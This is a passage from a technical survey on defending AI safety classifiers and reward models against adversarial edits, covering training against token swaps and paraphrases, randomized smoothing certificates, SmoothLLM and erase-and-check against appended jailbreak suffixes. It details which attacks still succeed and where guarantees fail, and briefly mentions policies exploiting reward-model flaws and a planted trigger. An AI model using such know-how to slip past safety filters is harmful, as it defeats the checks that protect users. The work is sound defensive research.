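| Guard model (parameters) | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard (1 billion) | 50.9 | 18.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA Guard (8 billion) | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Granite Guardian (2 billion) | 28.4 | 15.2 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
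| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 35.0 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |

The average flip rate fell from 36% to 15%, and accuracy rose in five of the six models. But the smaller ShieldGemma, which had the lowest flip rate after training, still classified fewer than half of the test responses correctly. Training may also have raised accuracy partly by lowering scores overall. If a guard model misses many harmful responses, an operator could get a similar gain by raising the safety score that a response needs to pass.

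On the unusual styles, such as legal prose and pirate talk, flip rates for confidently unsafe responses fell in all six models after training. For confidently safe responses, they rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger LLaMA Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian. The larger Granite Guardian's flip rate for ambiguous responses also rose, from 68.9% to 72.0%. If training lowered scores overall, it would cause more flips among confidently safe responses by bringing them closer to the threshold. The figures from before and after training also cover different responses, because training moves responses between the score groups.

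Individual examples show the benefit and the risk of this training. Before training, the larger LLaMA Guard gave "They should go back to their own country" a safety score of 0.02, but a more bureaucratic version of the sentence scored 0.50. Afterwards the scores were 0.06 and 0.19, so it flagged both. Training also lowered the score of "Prevent any unauthorized access" from 0.90 to 0.44, closer to the 0.12 for "Don't let anyone in". These two sentences now get the same label, but the model flags one that sounds like ordinary security advice. Faulty paraphrases do more harm in training data, where they can teach the model a mistake, than in a test, where they only distort the measurement.

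### Training against damaging edits

Pinneri and Louizos didn't test their models against deliberate attacks. Tamber and colleagues did so for reward models, and trained on several kinds of damaging edit. For three of them, they made a single edit to each training response and added a penalty if the edited version $\tilde{y}$ scored higher than the original:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

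The edits were simple changes to characters and words, HotFlip token swaps, and insertions of an unrelated sentence. None of these should improve a response, so it makes sense to penalize only score increases. But the penalty then doesn't apply to edits that sharply lower a good response's score, and these can also reverse a preference.

A fourth method perturbs the token embeddings instead of the text. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta$, moves it one step in the direction that raises the training loss, and keeps its length below a limit $\varepsilon$. The model then trains on the sum of the losses with and without the perturbation. This avoids a search over tokens, but the perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any real text. At the medium setting for reward models, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.0001, almost certainly far too small to reach another token's embedding.

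Tamber and colleagues also tried a paraphrase penalty like that of Wu and colleagues, and a combination of the four other methods. The table shows the success rate of each search against their 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength, with the average number of steps in brackets. For inserted sentences, any increase in score counts as a success. Accuracy is the average on two preference benchmarks.

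| Training edits | Simple changes | HotFlip swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Simple changes | 67.0 (256) | 88.0 (176) | 96.0 (71) | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7 (226) | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0 (148) | 92.7 (123) | 98.0 (66) | 1.99 | 63.3 |
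| Inserted sentences | 85.0 (163) | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 (128) | 94.0 (118) | 98.7 (61) | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Combination | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training on simple changes helped against HotFlip, and training on HotFlip's edits helped against simple changes. Training on both made both searches take almost three times as many steps. Accuracy hardly changed. But plausible word swaps still succeeded at least 96% of the time, whichever edits the model had trained on.

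With 32 times the weight on HotFlip swaps, the success rates of the three searches fell further, to 30%, 42% and 90%, and accuracy fell by half a point. Plausible word swaps then took 140 steps on average instead of 49.

Training a scorer to resist one kind of edit can make it more vulnerable to another. Training on embedding perturbations raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4% at both the weakest and the strongest settings. Training on inserted sentences made reward models more resistant to the searches, but it made rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, slightly easier to fool.

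Tamber and colleagues then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. They compared ordinary reward models with ones trained on the combination of edits, under two penalties for drifting from the original language model. With the stronger penalty, a judge preferred the responses of the language model trained with the medium-strength reward model 46% of the time, and those of the one trained with the ordinary reward model 40% of the time. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46% and 43%. The language models trained with the more robust reward models also tended to drift less, which suggests that they exploited fewer flaws in the reward.

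The advantage is small but statistically significant, and smoothness isn't the only possible cause. The medium-strength reward model was also more accurate than the ordinary one, at 67.8% compared with 66.9%. But accuracy is a less likely explanation, because a version with stronger training gave the language model much the same advantage while being only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

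### Why results on paraphrase training differ

Wu and colleagues found that training a reward model on paraphrases also made it more stable under very different edits. Tamber and colleagues found that training on paraphrases barely reduced the success of their searches, so they left it out of their combination.

Both results can hold because the tests are different. reWordBench applies each edit without checking its effect on the score, and usually alters both responses in the same way. Tamber and colleagues' searches alter only the rejected response and can try 256 variants at each of 512 steps, or 131,072 in all. If training reduced the share of damaging edits from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the average damage would fall by about 90%, but a search of that size would still include about 131 damaging edits if its variants were a random sample.

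The strength of the penalty may also matter. Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10, and Tamber and colleagues used weights between 1/2048 and 1/512. The scales of the rewards may differ, but Tamber and colleagues' score gaps would have to be at least 70 times as large as Wu and colleagues' for the penalties to be equally strong. Tamber and colleagues chose their weights by how well the model predicted preferences it hadn't trained on, which rules out weights that noticeably worsen those predictions, while Wu and colleagues accepted a loss of 3 points on Chat.

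Still, a larger weight didn't help within the range Tamber and colleagues tried. When they quadrupled it from the lowest setting to the highest, the average number of HotFlip steps fell from 124 to 91, slightly below the 94 for ordinary training. The difference between fixed and searched edits is therefore the more likely explanation. Running the same searches on Wu and colleagues' regularized model would help settle the question.

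### Teaching the model which differences matter

Penalizing a model for scoring paraphrases differently trains it to disregard changes in wording, but doesn't train it to respond to changes in quality. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains for both. A language model identifies features that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to rank each original answer against its rewrite with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

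To teach it what to ignore, Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie, and its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. This is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. A constant scorer would get every tie right but would do no better than guessing on the pairs that differ in quality, so training has a reason to avoid it. The researchers preferred unrelated questions to paraphrases because rewriting an answer can change its content by accident.

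In one experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on a reproduction of reWordBench. The gap between the two benchmarks narrowed only from 20.6 to 17.3 points, so more than half of the improvement on altered texts corresponds to a general gain in accuracy. Unlike Wu and colleagues' penalty, Crome did not reduce accuracy on the original texts.

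### Limiting the size of rewards

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at what ordinary training does to a reward model's final internal vectors. The length of the readout, the set of weights that turns the last vector into a score, stayed close to 1. Training instead increased the margin by moving the vectors of chosen and rejected responses further apart. They therefore added a penalty on the average reward in each batch of $B$ pairs:

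$$\lambda \left( \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \big[ r(x_i, y_{c,i}) + r(x_i, y_{r,i}) \big] \right)^2.$$

Hong and colleagues intend this penalty to restrain extreme rewards, and *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a paper on a related training method, describes it the same way. As written, however, it doesn't penalize a batch with rewards of +10 and −10, because their average is zero. The gradient Hong and colleagues give fits a different penalty, on the square of each reward. Whatever the mechanism, the lengths of the final vectors varied less after training with their penalty.

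On RM-Bench, the penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on pairs with subtle differences but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, leaving overall accuracy at 70%. Hong and colleagues tested unfamiliar prompts and responses from unfamiliar language models, not edits to a text, so the results are only indirect evidence about smoothness.

### Correcting a finished reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a learned correction to its score. The correction is a weighted sum of the sparse features used to detect the edited pairs. Training pushes reversed pairs back into the right order by a set margin and penalizes any correction to unedited responses.

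On the harmlessness data, this correction restored 81% to 100% of the preferences that added phrases had reversed, depending on the model, but only 20% to 65% of those that rewrites had reversed. On unedited pairs, 85% to 98% of the correct preferences stayed correct. The edits tested were of the same kinds used to train the correction.

For the planted trigger, the learned correction restored 21% of the reversed preferences, while suppressing features directly restored 95%. But when suppression was used against rewrites in the Qwen-based Skywork model, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to 60%. The learned correction left accuracy at 83%.

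## Guarantees from averaging over random edits

Training made Tamber and colleagues' reward models harder to fool, but it didn't guarantee that any particular edit would fail. Randomized smoothing can provide such guarantees. It replaces a scorer with its average over many randomly altered copies of the text, and a short proof limits how much a few edits can change that average. The proof works for scorers of any size or architecture because it doesn't require multiplying bounds over dozens of layers. However, the operator must run the scorer many times on each text, and the guarantee applies to the average, not the original scorer.

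### From random copies to a guarantee

Let $f$ be a safety classifier that outputs 1 if it flags a text and 0 if it doesn't. A random rule turns the text $x$ into an altered copy $z$, for example by hiding each token behind a mask symbol with probability 10%. The smoothed classifier is the probability that $f$ flags such a copy:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z|x)}[f(z)].$$

The system flags $x$ if $g(x) \geq \tau$. A text of 100 tokens has $2^{100}$ possible masked copies, so nobody can compute $g(x)$ exactly. Instead, the operator draws $N$ copies at random, runs $f$ on each and counts the flags. The count gives a lower bound on $g(x)$, which we can call $p_A$, at a chosen level of confidence such as 99%. If $f$ flags all $N$ copies, the bound is the probability at which $N$ flags in a row would happen only 1% of the time:

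$$p_A^N = 0.01, \qquad p_A = 0.01^{1/N}.$$

This is 0.955 for 100 copies, 0.9954 for 1,000 and 0.9999954 for a million. A standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, handles cases where $f$ flags only some of the copies.

The last step is to find the lowest value the average could take after $d$ edits, given only that it starts at $p_A$ or above. If that value is still at least $\tau$, no change of $d$ edits gets the text past the filter. This guarantee can fail for up to one text in 100, because the estimate of $g(x)$ may be too high. The calculation also needs scores with a known minimum and maximum, which probabilities have and rewards usually don't.

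### How much masking can guarantee

Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ at $d$ positions, and each token gets a mask with probability $\beta$. Choose the positions to mask at random and use the same positions for both texts. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ differences. The two copies are then identical, and $f$ must treat them alike. In all other cases at least one difference is visible, and the worst possibility is that $f$ flags the copy of $x$ and passes the copy of $x'$. Those cases have a total probability of $1 - \beta^d$, so

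$$g(x') \geq g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Chen and colleagues also prove that improving this bound requires knowing more about the classifier than $g(x)$, because some classifier with the same $g(x)$ attains the bound.

A single edit can therefore move the smoothed score by at most $1 - \beta$, which bounds its Lipschitz constant. With 88% masking, this bound is 0.12. For a text with a smoothed score of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, dividing the margin by 0.12 gives a radius of four edits. The formula above gives five, because each further edit reduces the lower bound on the score by less than the one before.

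Solving for $d$ gives the certified radius

$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - p_A + \tau)}{\ln \beta} \right\rfloor.$$

The radius is limited even if a classifier flags every copy of a harmful text. In that case $p_A = 1$, and the radius is the largest $d$ for which $\beta^d \geq \tau$. The table shows this maximum radius for several masking rates and thresholds, starting with the very low threshold that Chen and colleagues use.

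| Tokens masked | τ = 0.000046 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 44 | 13 | 3 |
| 90% | 94 | 28 | 6 |
| 95% | 194 | 58 | 13 |

At a threshold of 0.5, masking 10% of the tokens guarantees nothing, however good the classifier is. A guarantee against five substitutions requires masking about 87% of the tokens, which leaves about two tokens of a 15-token request.

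Small imperfections in the classifier also reduce the radius sharply. At 10% masking and the lowest threshold, the radius is four for a perfect average, two for an average of 0.999, one for 0.99 and zero for 0.9. In image classification, by contrast, an average of 0.6 can be enough for a large radius at a threshold of 0.5, as Chen and colleagues point out. Image noise usually changes every pixel by a small random amount, and two similar images produce largely the same noisy copies. When two texts differ in one token, a masked copy that shows that token could have come from only one of them.

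### Substituting tokens at random

Instead of masking tokens, the noise can replace each token, with probability $\beta$, by a different token drawn at random from the vocabulary. A noisy copy that shows the original token at an edited position could then also have come from the edited text, because the random replacement might have restored that token. This overlap should improve the guarantee.

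To find the worst case for any kind of noise, Chen and colleagues compare how likely each possible copy $z$ is under the two texts:

$$\frac{p(z|x')}{p(z|x)}.$$

The most damaging classifier flags copies in order of increasing ratio until its average for $x$ reaches $p_A$. Copies with low ratios come first because they add the least to the average for $x'$ relative to what they add to the average for $x$. The resulting average for $x'$ is the lowest possible for any classifier whose average for $x$ is $p_A$. With masks, every copy of $x$ has a ratio of either 0 or 1, which gives the formula above.

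With random substitution, the ratios lie between these extremes but very close to them. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with $\beta = 0.25$, a copy that has the original token at an edited position is about 150,000 times as likely to come from the original text as from the edited one, so the overlap is tiny. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the same $p_A$, random substitution gives a guarantee at least as strong as masking at any realistic noise level, and that the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. In 11 of the 12 cases they calculate at this vocabulary size, both kinds of noise give the same radius. In the remaining case, $p_A$ is right at the boundary between two radii.

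In practice, random substitution may even do worse than masking, because it doesn't show which tokens are noise. Chen and colleagues have another model repair each noisy copy before the classifier reads it. GPT-4o repaired masked copies well, but in copies with random substitutions it changed too many words and often replaced harmful words with harmless ones.

### Certified radii for real detectors

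Chen and colleagues built detectors by asking existing language models whether a request was safe. They certified the detectors on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with noise on 10% of the text, a million copies per request and the threshold of 0.000046. The table gives the average certified radius. In the last column, the radius is in characters instead of tokens because the noise was random characters.

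| Detector | Random tokens | Masks | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

The best of these detectors can therefore guarantee, on average, that a harmful request stays flagged after any two token substitutions. This covers trillions of possible edits, and AdvBench requests are so short that changing about three well-chosen tokens often makes one harmless anyway. But the guarantee doesn't cover insertions or deletions. The average guarantee for characters is at most 3.84, which is too few to cover replacing one five-letter word.

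The radii also depend on the unusual threshold. Chen and colleagues used the stored results for three of the detectors to recalculate the average radius under masking at higher thresholds. It fell from 1.64 to 1.15 at a threshold of 0.001, to 0.89 at 0.01, and to zero at 0.1 and 0.5. At the original threshold, using 10,000 copies per request instead of a million also lowered the average, to 1.39.

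A threshold of 0.000046 means that the system flags a text if the detector would flag about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Such a low threshold could cause many false alarms, so Chen and colleagues reduced them by instructing the detector to call unclear requests safe. They then tested the detector on prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions for chatbots, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. It flagged none of them, which means, with 99% confidence, that it would flag at most a 0.000046 share of each prompt's noisy copies. They used this bound as the threshold. They didn't check it on a separate set of harmless prompts, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be the most informative test.

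Such a low threshold also means the system needs a lot of compute to run, as well as to certify. The guarantee applies to the exact average, which the operator can only estimate. An edited text at the limit of the guarantee might have an average of 0.000046. If the operator checks 100 copies, the chance that the detector flags at least one is about 0.5%. Raising that chance to 99% takes about 100,000 copies for every incoming text. With fewer copies, the guarantee would still hold for the exact average, but the deployed filter could miss the text. The certification runs alone took Chen and colleagues about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

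Heavier masking would allow a higher threshold, but the detectors fail on short requests that are heavily masked. At the lowest threshold, the Llama-3 detector's average radius fell from 1.82 with 10% masking to 0.94 with 50% and 0.12 with 90%. With 90% masking at that threshold, a request has a radius of at least one if the detector flags just over 10% of its copies. An average radius of 0.12 means that at most 12% of the requests met even this condition. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have to flag 60% of the copies to cover one substitution.

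When GPT-4o filled in the masks instead of a smaller model, the average radius of the Llama-3 detector rose from 1.82 to 2.76. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after an edit has removed the important words, which raises the radius but might also make a harmless request look harmful. Lengthening the text helped more. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, so that at least one copy of every important word was likely to survive the masking. The average radius reached 3.88 at 10% masking and 6.84 at 25%, close to the maximums of four and seven. Natural long texts may spread their evidence less evenly, but the experiment suggests that strong guarantees are harder to get for short requests.

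### What the suffix figures cover

Chen and colleagues report larger radii for a setting meant to represent appended suffixes. They left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. The Llama-3 detector had an average radius of 6.57 with 25% masking, and 6.41 with random tokens instead of masks.

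These figures count substitutions after the tenth token, including in the padding, not suffix lengths. The guarantee would cover an added six-token suffix only if the suffix replaced six padding tokens and left the length of the text unchanged. The 20-token suffixes that researchers commonly use in attacks are well beyond the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover edits to the first ten tokens.

The radius can also be misleading because it grows with the masking rate. It averaged 12.35 at 50% masking and was infinite at 100%. At 100%, every token after the tenth is hidden, so later edits can't affect the detector's decision, but the detector would also miss a request whose harmful part starts at the eleventh token.

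Actual attacks on randomized defences fail more often than such radii would suggest. In tests with 20-token suffixes and full access to the system, defences that masked or replaced random tokens still refused 80% to 88% of requests under an attack that had cut refusals to nearly 0% for most deterministic defences. Chen and colleagues don't take this as evidence of robustness, because random noise makes it hard to identify which changes help, and the search may have missed edits that work.

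### Deleting words to cover insertions

A guarantee for word substitutions doesn't cover even one added word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) solve this by deleting each word with probability $p$ instead of masking words at random. The classifier then reads the remaining words, with no markers where words were removed.

If someone inserts a word, the random deletion removes it with probability $p$, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original text. The new average is therefore at least $p \cdot g(x)$. If someone substitutes a word, the deletion removes the word in that position from both texts with probability $p$, so the average falls by at most $1 - p$, as under masking. If someone removes a word, the original text already had a probability $p$ of losing it, so the new average is at least $(g(x) - 1 + p)/p$.

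With 90% deletion and an original average of 0.97, one insertion leaves at least 0.873, one substitution at least 0.870 and one removal at least 0.967. Substitution is the worst of the three. Huang and colleagues prove that the radius for any mixture of edits is the same as the radius for substitutions alone:

$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B)\big)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

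where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the average for the most likely class and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up. Covering insertions and removals costs nothing extra in the formula. For two classes, it is equivalent to the masking formula with a threshold of 0.5, so the ceilings are again 3, 6 and 13 edits at deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a small language model that they fine-tuned on texts with deleted words. They computed each certificate from 4,000 copies at 95% confidence. The table shows the deletion rate they highlight for each of five datasets.

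| Task (average words) | Words deleted | Accuracy without and with smoothing | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (38) | 80% | 94.8% → 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% → 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (228) | 90% | 98.0% → 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 90% | 99.2% → 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news (385) | 95% | 94.2% → 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The spam classifier's results are much stronger than the safety detectors', and they used an ordinary threshold and 1/250 as many copies. The classifier reached the maximum radius for at least half of the emails. This required giving the same answer on about 97% of copies, although an average copy kept only 23 of the email's 228 words.

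Each edit applies to a whole word, as separated by spaces, so a misspelling counts as one edit however many tokens it changes. This makes a radius of six words more useful than a radius of six tokens.

The method works well when the evidence is spread through a long text. Spam and unreliable news have many telltale words, so a random tenth of them is usually enough to classify the text. Huang and colleagues note that the sentiment of a film review may depend on one adjective or a "not", and smoothing reduced accuracy most on reviews. Harmful requests can also depend on a single word, and most are far shorter than reviews. A classifier that reads long responses may be a better candidate, since a page of harmful instructions could contain many separate signs of harm. Huang and colleagues didn't test guard models, so this is a guess.

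Deletion also seems to use the classifier's capacity better than masking. Huang and colleagues compared their method with RanMASK, an earlier masking method. At the same accuracy on satirical news, theirs certified up to $10^{10}$ times as many altered texts, and it ran about three times as fast because the copies were shorter. The number of certified texts makes the advantage look larger than it is, since allowing one more edit multiplies that number enormously. The median radius on satirical news was 8 for deletion and 7 for RanMASK, and the medians were equal on the other four datasets.

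Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. A search that replaced words with synonyms reduced the accuracy of the ordinary film review classifier to 8%, while the smoothed version still had 54% accuracy. The figures for longer texts may be too favourable, because Huang and colleagues counted any attack that took longer than ten minutes as a failure. One attack on the satirical news classifier never finished in time, so the accuracy stayed at 93.2%.

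### SmoothLLM's assumption about fragile attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies random noise to the input of a whole language model instead of a classifier. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the language model answer all of them. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

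The idea came from the observation that changing just 10% of the characters in an attack suffix found by automatic search reduced its success rate to below 1% for some kinds of change. Robey and colleagues therefore assumed that such suffixes are "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds otherwise.

Under this assumption, the chance that the defence works follows from counting. Suppose the prompt has $n$ characters, the suffix has $s$ of them, and the system changes $c$ characters at random. The probability that at least $k$ changes fall in the suffix is

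$$\alpha = \binom{n}{c}^{-1} \sum_{i=k}^{c} \binom{s}{i}\binom{n-s}{c-i},$$

and the defence succeeds if at least half of the $N$ copies defeat the attack:

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Unlike the certificates described so far, Robey and colleagues' formula applies only to a suffix that is already known to be fragile. Chen and colleagues' bound, for example, holds for every substitution within the radius, including ones that nobody has thought of.

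The assumption also turns out to be false for real suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how attack success changes with the number of altered characters in two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, with random character replacements, they fitted the curve

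$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

This never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change, so no value of $k$ satisfies the original assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, that the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1 - \varepsilon$. In their worked example, an organization accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which the fitted curve reaches at $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the system changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, and multiplying by 0.95 gives $\alpha \geq 0.929$. They suggest using ten copies for the defense to succeed 95% of the time, but by their formula ten copies would give 99.998%, and two would give 99.5%.

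These numbers look far too good, probably in part because of how the study estimates $\varepsilon$. The assumption is about a single suffix, but the measured success rate is an average over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any change and the other 95% fail after any change. The average success rate is 5%, as in the example, but the defence would succeed at most 95% of the time however many copies it made, because more copies don't help against the suffixes that survive.

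An attacker can also search for suffixes that survive random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers don't adapt to the random changes within a run, and they estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. Chen and colleagues attacked SmoothLLM with a search that took the whole defence into account, and only 62% to 68% of the requests still led to a refusal, depending on the language model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra had studied two of the three models. Chen and colleagues recognized refusals by fixed phrases, so some of the remaining answers may have been harmless, but the refusal rate is still far below 99.998%. The weaker assumption describes known attacks more accurately, but measurements of those attacks can't provide a guarantee against new ones.

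### A printed condition that is too weak

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger radii than any of these studies. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, always keeps the system prompt and the formatting. It shows the language model a random subset of $k$ of the $N$ other tokens and blocks attention to the rest. A majority vote over many subsets decides whether to refuse. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to judge prompts with most of the tokens hidden.

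If someone substitutes $r$ tokens, the probability that none of them is in the subset is

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{N-r}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

This plays the same role as $\beta^d$ under masking. In the remaining cases, the worst possibility is that every vote moves from the leading class to the other one. The leader's share can then fall by $1 - \rho$ and the other's can rise by $1 - \rho$, so the decision is safe if

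$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho).$$

The proof in Cheng and colleagues' paper derives this condition, but the paper's theorem and the algorithm that calculates the radius both use $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\rho$. The printed condition requires a margin that is smaller by 1, which is the full range a margin can cover.

A counterexample shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose the system keeps 70% of the tokens and every vote is for refusal, so the margin is 1. An attacker substitutes one token that makes the model comply whenever that token is in the subset. The token is in 70% of the subsets, so compliance wins by 70% to 30%. The printed condition requires only a margin above 0.4 here, so it would certify the prompt. Cheng and colleagues describe the same kind of classifier to argue that nobody can improve their bound.

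Under the correct condition, a guarantee against one substitution requires a margin above $2k/N$. No margin can exceed 1, so a system that keeps at least half of the tokens can't guarantee anything. For each setting, the table compares the largest radius the correct condition allows with the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest valid radius |
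|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 28 | 6 |

The printed condition doesn't fully explain the reported figures either. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 subsets and 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote gives a margin slightly below 1. With 70% of tokens kept, the printed condition allows a radius of at most seven, but they report a median of eight and, in their main comparison, an average of 14.6. With 50% kept, it allows at most 13, but they report a median of 15 and an average of 18.4.

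The paper's attack results don't depend on the theorem. Keeping 70% of the tokens lowered the success rate of one automatic attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But these figures may also be unreliable, because the paper gives the accuracy for this setting on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another.

The settings that give a valid guarantee badly damage the language model. By the lower set of figures, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.3% with 90% of the tokens kept to 48.6% with 20% and 34.2% with 10%. An operator could avoid this by smoothing only a separate safety classifier and letting the language model read the whole prompt. But to cover more than one substitution at an ordinary threshold, the classifier would still have to recognize a harmful request from less than 30% of its tokens.

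## Guarantees from deleting tokens and checking what remains

Randomized smoothing applies to any substitution of a few tokens, but for short harmful requests its guarantees covered only about two substitutions, even with the best detectors. A simpler method, erase-and-check, gives much larger guarantees if the attacker only adds tokens to the original request, as in suffix attacks. Kumar and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it was the first certificate for filters that screen prompts.

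### The rule and its proof

Erase-and-check needs a safety filter, which can be any classifier that labels a text harmful or safe, and a maximum number of deletions, $d$. To guard against suffixes, the system runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. If the filter flags any of these texts, the system blocks the prompt.

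Suppose the filter flags a harmful request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Once the system has deleted as many tokens as the suffix contains, only $P$ remains. The filter flags $P$, so the system blocks $P + \alpha$. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works or how the attacker chose the suffix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, but 21 runs of the filter are enough to block $P$ followed by any of them.

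Some filters are random, for example a language model that samples its verdict. The system is then at least as likely to block $P + \alpha$ as the filter is to flag $P$. Averaged over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts, with 1 for "flagged" and 0 for "not flagged", this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P + \alpha)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\big[f(P)\big] \quad \text{whenever } |\alpha| \leq d,$$

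where $f$ is the filter and $\mathrm{EC}$ is erase-and-check.

### Why one flag is enough

A majority vote over the same texts would give a much weaker guarantee. With $d = 20$ and a 20-token suffix, 20 of the 21 texts still contain part of the suffix, and the attack may fool the filter on all of them. The filter is certain to flag only the last text, which is the original request. That one flag is enough for erase-and-check, but a majority vote would need 11.

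Kumar and colleagues prove that if the filter flags $s$ of the texts checked for the original request, a majority vote can't cover a suffix longer than

$$\min\big(s - 1,\; \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\big).$$

For $d = 20$, that is ten tokens at best. Even this would require the filter to flag the original request and all ten of its shortened versions. "Write a blog post promoting the use of illegal drugs or substances" becomes harmless after five words are deleted, so a good filter would not flag the shorter versions.

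Randomized smoothing with a threshold close to zero approaches the same one-flag rule, but it must estimate a tiny probability from random samples. Erase-and-check tests every deletion on its list, so its guarantee has no sampling error.

### What different insertions cost

The same proof works for tokens added elsewhere, as long as the system tries every deletion that could undo the addition. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, the system tries deleting each block of up to $d$ tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it tries deleting each set of up to $d$ tokens. The table shows how many shortened texts the filter must check for a 100-token prompt, including any tokens the attacker added.

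| Where the attacker adds tokens | Number of shortened texts | $d = 3$ | $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d$ | 3 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | $nd - d(d-1)/2$ | 297 | 1,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | $\sum_{i=1}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$ | 166,750 | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

With $k$ separate blocks, the number grows roughly as $(nd)^k$.

Kumar and colleagues measured running times on one A100 graphics processor, using DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as a filter. For a single inserted block, the average was 0.30 seconds per prompt with up to 30 tokens deleted. For scattered insertions, it was 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens deleted, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

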